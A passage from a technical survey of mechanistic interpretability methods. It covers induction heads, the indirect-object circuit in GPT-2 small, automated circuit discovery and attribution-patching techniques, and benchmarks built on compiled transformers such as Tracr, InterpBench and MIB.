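The shared timing could have another explanation. Other mechanisms that also need heads in different layers to work together might have formed at the same moment, and these might have caused much of the improvement. To test this, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key mixed in the key from the position before:

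k_j ← σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

The model learns a number α for each head, and σ converts it into a share between 0 and 1. The key at B can now carry information about A without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier.

The strongest evidence came from ablations of small models without MLPs, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers considered their ablations of small models with MLPs only suggestive of how much in-context learning the heads account for, and they had no ablations of their large models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. One attends to the matching word in an earlier translation of the sentence. Another gives about 65% of its attention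 to earlier lines of the same category on lines such as "June grape: 1". These are selected examples, so they make it plausible that induction heads have a broad role but don't show how large that role is.

Later work has filled part of this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of all induction heads to zero in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested the models on synthetic sequences that they had to learn from context. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did far worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models. This is causal evidence from ordinary pretrained models, but the task was built from recurring token patterns, where induction heads would be expected to matter most.

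Recent work also helps explain why these heads appear suddenly. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a simplified transformer on a minimal task moves its weights only within a 19-dimensional space. In their experiments, just three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of an induction head. For long contexts, the time until one appears grows roughly with the square of the context length.

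### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers still test new methods on the circuits found in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The most familiar is the one Wang and colleagues found for identifying indirect objects. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple rule is enough: list the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

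The researchers generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John". GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The researchers also made corrupted versions by replacing the original names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated and no answer stood out.

Ordinary activation patching cannot show which heads communicate directly, because a change to an early head alters the input of everything after it. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the influence of one head, the sender, on one chosen receiver:

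1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the corrupted one, and save all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's activation from the corrupted run. Hold every other head at its original value, but let the MLPs compute as usual.
3. Record what the receiver gets in this run. The receiver may be the final residual stream, or the queries, keys or values of a later head.
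4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value, and see how far the logit difference moves.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through them, leaving the direct connection. The researchers repeated this, working backwards from the output, and found 26 heads. The table lists them by layer and head number, both counted from zero, with the earliest stages first.

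| Class | Heads | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
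| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The three name movers had the largest positive direct effect on the output. On average, they give "Mary" 59% of their attention. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues applied the heads' weights to the residual stream at many different names. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers guess that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

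The name movers copy names, but something must make them copy "Mary" rather than "John". Path patching into the name movers' queries pointed to four earlier heads. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. They attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on both the name to avoid and the position of its first occurrence.

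To separate the two, the researchers replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from sentences where the name, the position or both were different. They could approximate the resulting logit difference by

2.31 · S_pos + 0.99 · S_tok

S_pos is 1 when the position information is correct and −1 when it points to "Mary". S_tok is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for "Mary". In the formula, position matters more than twice as much as the name. When both are reversed, the formula gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. The model then prefers "John" about as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

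The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position in these heads' output reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name while keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads are usually described as attending to "went" to predict "went" again, but in this circuit they pass on the position of the first "John". A head's behaviour on random tokens therefore doesn't fully show its role in a particular task.

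### What the tests of the circuit showed

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, they expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their behaviour. Eight became backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble the originals, and the other four behave in more varied ways. The negative name movers also worked less strongly against the right answer, and one began to support it. The researchers suspect that this redundancy comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and may have favoured models that can do without any single part.

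Path patching shows that the name movers contribute more to the answer than any other heads, but they would look almost irrelevant if judged by ablation alone. Someone who stopped after the first round of path patching would also have missed the eight backups.

The 26 heads kept 87% of the logit difference in a test that left every MLP intact. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the model's ability to do the task, so the circuit explains the role of attention but leaves the MLPs' contribution unexplained. In the minimality tests, each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value at least once, though some barely exceeded that.

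The tests for completeness gave mixed results. The circuit and the model behaved alike when the researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes, from both. But an automatic search for harder cases found sets whose removal left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative heads and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger circuit missed it by 0.46. Choosing by faithfulness alone would therefore favour the less complete circuit. A good faithfulness score also does not rule out other circuits that would do as well.

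Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If GPT-2 small identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names occur twice. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the added length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of this example without knowing the circuit, but it is still evidence that the explanation holds for sentences other than those they derived it from.

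### Removing edges automatically

Finding a circuit by hand takes a great deal of work, and most of it goes into patching. Conmy and colleagues automated this part with an algorithm called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. Its user supplies the prompts, their corrupted versions, a graph of the model and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works from the output towards the input:

1. Take a node and one of the edges that lead into it. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt, and run the model.
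2. Compare the model's next-token probabilities with the original ones. If the edge has made them worse by less than τ, remove it for good. Otherwise restore it.
3. Do the same for the node's other edges, then move to the next node back. The edges that remain at the end are the circuit.

The measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If G is the whole model, H the current circuit and H_new the circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

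D_KL(G ‖ H_new) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ

A larger threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

For a broader comparison, Conmy and colleagues treated circuits found by hand as correct. They calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 when a method separates the circuit's edges perfectly from the rest and about 0.5 when it picks edges at random. ACDC scored 0.87 on the indirect-object task and 0.85 on greater-than, but the results depended heavily on the measure used. Replacing the KL divergence with the measure designed for the greater-than task lowered the score on that task to 0.46, which is no better than chance.

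ACDC also tends to miss components that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues used it to maximise the logit difference on the indirect-object task, it didn't recover the negative name movers, since removing them improves the score. When they used the KL divergence instead, it found them only at very small thresholds. Backup components pose a similar problem for any method that removes edges one at a time. The reference circuits aren't fully reliable either, because the people who found them probably included edges that don't matter and overlooked some that do. Researchers have therefore also tested the methods on models whose mechanism they know in advance.

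### Estimating effects from gradients

ACDC runs the model at least once for every edge it considers, which becomes too expensive in large models. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, estimates all the effects together. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied it to edges. For a measure L and an edge that carries the activation e,

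L(x_clean | do(e = e_corr)) − L(x_clean) ≈ (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean

The left side is the true effect of patching the edge. The right side estimates that effect the way Schwettmann and colleagues' score does for image neurons, but with the corrupted value in place of zero. Estimating the effects of all the edges takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

Syed and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of this estimate and kept the highest-ranked ones. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched the hand-found ones better than ACDC's did. This surprised them, because the estimates were poor. On a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and typically overstated them by a factor of about two. Deciding which edges belong in a circuit presumably takes less precision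 than measuring each edge's effect. Running ACDC on the remaining edges improved the result further. The method cannot use the KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, and every gradient there is zero.

For example, suppose the measure is the square of an activation that is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The true effect of patching is 1 − 9 = −8. The slope at 3 is 6, so attribution patching gives (1 − 3) × 6 = −12. It overestimates the size of the effect because it uses a slope of 6 for the whole change, but the slope falls to 2 as the activation falls to 1.

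Integrated gradients, a technique from 2017, uses the average slope between the two values instead:

(a_corr − a_clean) · ∫₀¹ m′(a_clean + t · (a_corr − a_clean)) dt

Here m′ is the slope of the measure m, and t moves from the clean value to the corrupted one. In the example the average slope is 4, which gives the correct answer of −8. Researchers compute the slope at a few points, often ten, with a separate backward pass for each. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) scores all edges together at each point, which keeps the computation manageable. Following a separate path for each head is more exact but much slower. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) estimates that this slower method takes about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task at 8 billion parameters.

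Zhang and Wang propose a correction that takes less compute, needing only one extra backward pass. If δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the slope changes, the main part of the error is ½ · δᵀHδ. In the example this is ½ × (−2)² × 2 = 4, and adding it to −12 again gives −8. They found that most of the error comes from how later parts of the network respond, and little from the patched component itself. A correction that used only the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

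For large changes in activation, the correction is split into several steps. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction in one step | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients per head, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
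| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |
| Backward passes per head and prompt | 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

With the same amount of compute, the five-step correction is about as accurate as integrated gradients. A single step can overshoot badly, as it did on Pythia-410M. On the factual task, every method is still very inaccurate, so even the better estimates cannot replace direct patching of the components that a study depends on.

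Such errors can change which heads end up in a circuit. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, one of the previous-token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, ranks seventh by its true effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching understates this effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, outside the top 20, which is the number of heads Zhang and Wang counted as correct. Their correction moves it up to 12th. Many estimates are already accurate enough, so they suggest correcting only those that would change by a large fraction. On GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every estimate, with 28% of the computation.

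Relevance patching (RelP) changes the gradient calculation. *RelP* (2025), by Jafari and colleagues, introduced it for circuits, and Arora and colleagues developed a version at the same time. Arora and colleagues' version leaves the forward run unchanged but treats parts of the model's nonlinear operations as constants in the backward pass. For instance, the function SiLU, which many MLPs use, multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1. RelP holds σ(x) at its current value, which makes the function a straight line through zero with slope σ(x). Where the model multiplies two activations, the method halves the gradient of each so that their product does not count twice. The score is the change in activation multiplied by this modified gradient, and it takes a single backward pass.

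RelP followed true patching effects more closely than attribution patching did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Its inventors tested both on 100 indirect-object prompts in models ranging from three sizes of GPT-2 to Qwen2 7B. Arora and colleagues' version also holds the attention pattern constant, so it misses any influence a component has only by changing where a later head attends. The S-inhibition heads work mainly in this way, so the scores for such heads may be too low.

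### The methods that lead in 2026

No single method is best for every purpose. RelP seems the best of those that need only a few passes through the model. Arora and colleagues found that it did best on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a shared set of tests for locating circuits. In nearly all their own comparisons, it beat integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes. It also works on single neurons and on features learned by a second network. Zhang and Wang's correction is the main option for accurate estimates of single heads in models with 8 billion parameters or more. They left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail, so it is unclear which of the two is more accurate on the same components.

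EAP-IG is still in common use. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied it to two 7-billion-parameter language models and to versions of them retrained to fill in masked words in any order. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model. On the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, the edges kept in both a model and its retrained version made up only 5% to 29% of those kept in either. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they did not try to explain every part, and they describe these sets of edges as summaries of the most influential computation, not as complete circuits.

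All these methods begin again from nothing for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a program to search for circuits by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The program starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG scores highest for a behaviour. At each step it can remove between 1 and 30 edges, remove everything that leaves one component, or stop. Its reward is the change in

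Φ = w · (1 − k/3000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left, f is faithfulness and τ is here the faithfulness it has to reach. The weight λ is much larger than w, so the program gains by removing edges only while the circuit stays faithful. Khadka bases faithfulness on the KL divergence, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a circuit without edges.

After training on twelve variants of the indirect-object, greater-than and Python documentation tasks, the program found circuits for seven behaviours that were not in its training. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", its circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.997 with 628 edges. It did worse on a simple syllogism, reaching 0.83 with 1,175 edges, but 80 more rounds of training on that task raised faithfulness to 0.92 and cut the circuit to 290 edges. Between 30% and 50% of the edges the program kept had EAP-IG rankings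 too low for a circuit of the same size. Removing these edges reduced faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours, so the program had learned to do more than follow the EAP-IG ranking.

Khadka compared it with ACDC and EAP-IG at a target faithfulness of 0.9. The results for the last three behaviours in this table include the further training.

| Behaviour | ACDC: edges | ACDC: forward passes | EAP-IG: edges | MechRL: edges | MechRL: forward passes |
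|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 | 2,528 |
| Greater-than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 | 2,529 |
| "He" or "she" | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | 3,000 (target missed) | 290 | 2,446 |
| Capital of a country | 113 (only 0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (target missed) | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

ACDC, the oldest of the three, still found the smallest faithful circuit for nine of the ten behaviours. EAP-IG needs by far the least computation, and does well when a behaviour depends on a few strong connections. The learned search takes fewer passes than ACDC, but the table leaves out the roughly 600,000 passes used to train it. It saves an average of nearly 6,000 passes per behaviour, so it would have to handle about a hundred new behaviours to make up for its training. The further training takes another 40,000 passes each time, more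 than an ACDC search. Khadka therefore claims only that a program can learn to find circuits and apply the skill to new behaviours, not that it saves computation.

So far this works only in GPT-2 small, and only where the first 3,000 edges contain a faithful circuit. Khadka had to leave out induction, although its two-head mechanism is among the best understood in the field. The candidate edges contained a faithful circuit for induction only when there were about 16,000 of them, half of the model's edges.

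## Checking the methods on compiled transformers

ACDC, EAP-IG and Khadka's learned search return circuits of very different sizes for the same behaviour. In a trained model, nobody can tell which is closest to the true circuit, even with a circuit found by hand or a good faithfulness score. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that the tests used to evaluate circuits have the same problem as the search methods. A test is trustworthy only if it accepts true circuits and rejects false ones, and researchers can check this only on a network whose true circuit they already know.

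*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. Researchers can run an interpretability method on the model and compare the result with the program.

### A programming language for transformers

The programs are written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A program begins with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and derives new sequences of the same length from them. It has three main operations:

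- **Element-wise operations** compute a new value at each position from the values already there. For a three-token input, adding 1 to the positions gives 1, 2, 3.
- **Select** compares every position with every other and records whether a condition holds, for instance whether one token equals another. The result is a square table of true and false values.
- **Aggregate** uses such a table to average the values of a sequence. If the table selects the first two positions and the sequence is 10, 20, 30, the result is 15.

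In a transformer, an MLP can carry out the element-wise operations. An attention head can carry out a select by attending to particular positions, and an aggregate by adding up the information from them. For example, a program can reverse a word by selecting, for each position, the position equally far from the other end, and then aggregating the letters.

The language also has a transformer's limits. Only the aggregate operation can move information between positions. A program cannot repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

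### From a program to weights

The main example in Lindner and colleagues' work is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

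Tracr first builds a graph of these operations and computes which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately. An element-wise operation becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table if its inputs and outputs are categories and as a piecewise linear function if they are numbers. A select and its aggregate become one attention head. Finally, Tracr assigns these blocks to layers and writes out the weight matrices.

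Each variable has a part of the residual stream that no other variable uses in any layer, and these parts are at right angles to each other. A categorical variable takes one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable takes a single dimension. In the example, the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs.

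The table follows the input x a c x through the compiled model.

| Component | What it computes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Position (and the token itself) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Attention layer 1 | Nothing | | | | |
| MLP layer 1 | is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention layer 2 | frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| MLP layer 2 | Nothing | | | | |

Two layers are empty because the architecture alternates between attention and MLPs and always starts with attention, whereas this program needs an MLP first.

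The head in the second attention layer turns a table of true and false values into shares of attention. It gives each selected position a score of 1 and every other position 0, multiplies the scores by 100, and applies the softmax function. At "c", the selected tokens "x", "a" and "c" each receive a third of the attention, and the later "x" receives practically none. The head averages their marks of 1, 0 and 0 and writes 1/3 into the dimension for frac_prevs.

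Softmax always distributes all of the attention, so Tracr also puts an extra token at the start of the input for the head to attend to when a program selects nothing. It can give that token a score of 1/2, which is lower than the score of any selected position but higher than the scores of all the others.

Since the researchers know the function of every weight, they know what a method should find. The token must reach the first MLP, the MLP's output must reach the head, and the head's output must reach the end of the model. The positions must also reach the head, because they determine where it attends.

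### Squeezing the model into fewer dimensions

Trained models probably don't reserve separate dimensions for every variable. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to make their compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They trained a single matrix W that converts the original D dimensions into a smaller number d, and they left all the other weights as they were. Every layer reads from and writes to the smaller stream through W. The training minimised

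L_out + Σ_i (h_i(x) − ĥ_i(x))²

where L_out measures the error in the final output, h_i(x) is the output of layer *i* in the original model, and ĥ_i(x) is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term is meant to keep the intermediate steps the same.

The fraction program needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to work essentially as well as before. With 8 dimensions, W mostly kept separate dimensions for the task variables, such as is_x and frac_prevs. It dropped the dimensions for the tokens a, b and c, since the program only needs to know whether a token is "x". It mapped the positions to overlapping directions. Only one position is active at a time, so this matches earlier findings that networks use superposition for features that rarely occur together.

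In the same experiment, the input dimension for "x" and the variable is_x, which carry nearly the same information, came to share part of the space. Earlier work on superposition had not covered this effect. In a model that computes in several steps, how two features are stored may therefore depend on whether one is computed from the other. The result comes from one small program, and the researchers present it as a case study.

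Compression did not always preserve the original steps. Another program sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting, for each number, how many in the list are no larger, and using that count as its place in the sorted list. The compiled model stores the place as a category, with one dimension for each possible value. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. The compressed model apparently stored the place as a number in a single dimension instead.

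This happened even though the training penalised any change in the layers' outputs. The program no longer described how the compressed sorting model stored its variables, so the model could no longer serve as an exact answer key. The result also shows that a correct output is weak evidence about the steps that produced it.

### Circuit finders on compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, one that computes the fraction of x's and one that reverses a list. When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. When it used activations from a corrupted input, its AUC for edges was 0.679 on one model and 0.200 on the other, which is far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

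*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) attributes this kind of failure to the reference circuit used to grade the methods. It reports that the edges a compiled model needs depend on whether researchers replace activations with zeros or with activations from another input. Three automatic methods, including ACDC, recovered the full circuit perfectly when they used the same type of replacement as the reference circuit, but failed to recover all of it when the types differed.

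The fraction program shows how the two keys can differ. Its attention head uses positions to decide where to attend. Replacing the positions with zeros prevents the head from finding the earlier tokens, but replacing them with the positions from another input of the same length changes nothing, because both inputs have the same positions. So even a researcher who knows all the weights cannot say whether the connection that carries the positions belongs in the circuit without first deciding whether to explain everything the model does or only what varies between inputs.

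A perfect score can also overstate how well a method works. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an AUC of 1.0 on four compiled models. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few learned features. But the correct circuit was defined to include any part of an attention head whose output was not zero. Unused parts of a compiled model output exactly zero, so a much simpler method could pass that test.

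### Known circuits with more natural weights

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with known circuits but without the zeros that reveal them, so they built InterpBench, a benchmark of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, they trained a new transformer to carry out the same steps as a model compiled by Tracr. The last follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

The researchers started from an existing technique, interchange intervention training, which assigns each component of the compiled model to a component of the new one and trains the new model to react to patching in the same way. Suppose the compiled model computes the fraction of x's so far for the input x a c x, but with is_x taken from a run on c x x a. The values of is_x are now 0, 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 0, 0, 1, so the output changes from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. The new model has to produce the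 same changed output when the researchers patch the component assigned to is_x.

This training never patches the components that have no assigned role, so they can help compute the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. They added a second requirement, which they call strictness, that patching an unassigned component must leave the correct answer unchanged. In the example, patching a spare attention head with its activation on c x x a must leave the output at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. They trained the 16 main models until the models met both requirements on every validation example.

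The weights of the resulting models are distributed much like those of normally trained ones. When the researchers ran ACDC at various thresholds and removed everything it rejected, the new models' accuracy also followed that of normally trained models more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did. After the strict training, patching the unassigned components with activations from another input does not affect the output, but setting some of them to zero does, because a component can contribute a constant that later parts depend on.

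On the 16 main models, ACDC and EAP-IG performed best, with no statistically significant difference between them. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses training to choose the components to keep. Earlier comparisons on a few tasks had not shown which of those two methods was better.

Plain attribution patching did poorly, possibly more because of the benchmark than the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, perhaps because they had trained the models to perfection. Attribution patching relies on the gradient at a single point, so small gradients would hurt it more than EAP-IG or ACDC.

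A known circuit also lets researchers see what kinds of mistakes a method makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares a new method, CircuitLasso, with attribution patching and EAP-IG on 16 InterpBench cases. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 edges per case, and CircuitLasso missed 1.90. Missed edges made up between 72% and 81% of each method's errors. This share depends partly on how many edges researchers tell a method to keep, but it suggests that an automatically found circuit is more likely to be incomplete than to include edges that do not belong.

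### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

InterpBench covers only very small models. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines one known circuit with tests on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Its tasks are the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, and school science questions.

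For the ordinary models there is no answer key, so the benchmark relies on faithfulness. A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even when they outperform the whole model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's, so zero is best. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size has a CMD of 0.1. Circuits with fewer than a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of the range of circuit sizes, so a method can get a very low CMD even if its smallest circuits match the model poorly.

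Mueller and colleagues trained the fifth model to follow a known indirect-object circuit, so they could compare the edges directly and report an AUC. The table below lists these scores alongside the CMD for the same task in two ordinary models. It also includes three entries from a competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe the competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

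| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, corrupted inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
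| EAP-IG, path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Combination of four methods (2025) | not tested | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Filtering out unstable edges (2025) | not tested | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scoring whole paths (2025) | not tested | 0.02 | 0.57 |

Faithfulness and agreement with the known circuit can rank methods very differently. Exact patching, which measures the effect of every edge instead of estimating it, ties for the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 small but does worse than random at recovering the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that testing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. By contrast, attribution patching with mean ablation has the second-best AUC in the table but a poor CMD on GPT-2 small.

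The differences in AUC should be treated with caution because they come from a single small model. A random ranking should score about 0.5 on average but scored 0.44 here, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods may be noise. The results do show that a low CMD does not guarantee that a method finds the right edges.

The newer entries improve the faithfulness scores only slightly on these tasks, where the older methods were already close to the limit. The combination of methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with a path between inputs. Filtering out edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples gave low CMDs on most tasks, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1, where EAP-IG scored 0.13 or 0.14. None of the new entries has a score on the known circuit, so nobody knows whether they find circuits closer to the true one or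 only improve faithfulness.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the carried digit in an addition. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the relevant directions from examples of how the value should change the output. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations. This part has no answer key either, because the intermediate values are the researchers' hypotheses about how the models work.

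### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, looked more closely at whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with circuits found by hand. For each model, they compared circuits of the same size. They called a circuit better if it gave the intact model's answers more often on new prompts when everything outside the circuit was patched from other prompts. On the greater-than task, they counted valid completions instead.

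They first made altered versions of the known circuits by swapping some components for others. In one InterpBench model, with zero ablation, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In these cases, the worse circuit gave the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average than the other circuit. This is an extreme case, and zero ablation is known to be unreliable in these models. When they used activations from other prompts instead of zeros, the worse circuit had the better score in less than 10% of these comparisons on every InterpBench model.

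They then compared pairs of circuits that automatic methods had found in the InterpBench models. The table gives the share of pairs in which the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score.

| Method that found the circuits | Activations from other prompts | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% |
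| Subnetwork probing on edges | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

Most of these mistakes had little effect. With activations from other prompts, the preferred circuits were worse by less than half a percentage point on average. For the four tasks in ordinary language models, the corresponding error rates were 13% to 24%, higher than on InterpBench for every method except subnetwork probing, and the average losses were between 0.9 and 2 points.

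Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the ablation itself, which changes the inputs to the remaining components. They selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals around the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then ranked higher on faithfulness.

Their standard for a better circuit is also based on behaviour, and the InterpBench results show its limits. On all ten models, the circuits from EAP-IG matched the model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known circuit of the same size. For one model, the EAP-IG circuits averaged 100% and the known circuit 97.8%. EAP-IG usually found 30 different circuits per model, and at most one of them could have been the known circuit. Many wrong or partly wrong circuits can therefore do as well as or better than the right one on a behavioural test.

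### Turning weights back into programs

A more ambitious test is to recover the program instead of the circuit. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) describes a transformer trained to translate the weights of compiled models back into code. Its training data came from about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled with Tracr. The trained transformer reproduced 26% of 1,000 new programs exactly, and in 73% of cases its program gave the same outputs as the original.

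The higher figure is weaker evidence about the algorithm than it may seem, because a decompiled program can give the right outputs but describe different steps. When Thurnherr and Riesen ran a sample of their programs on 1,000 inputs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5% were exact duplicates. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiled, and it learned only from compiled weights, which are sparse and orderly. Thurnherr and Riesen count both as obstacles to using it on ordinary models.

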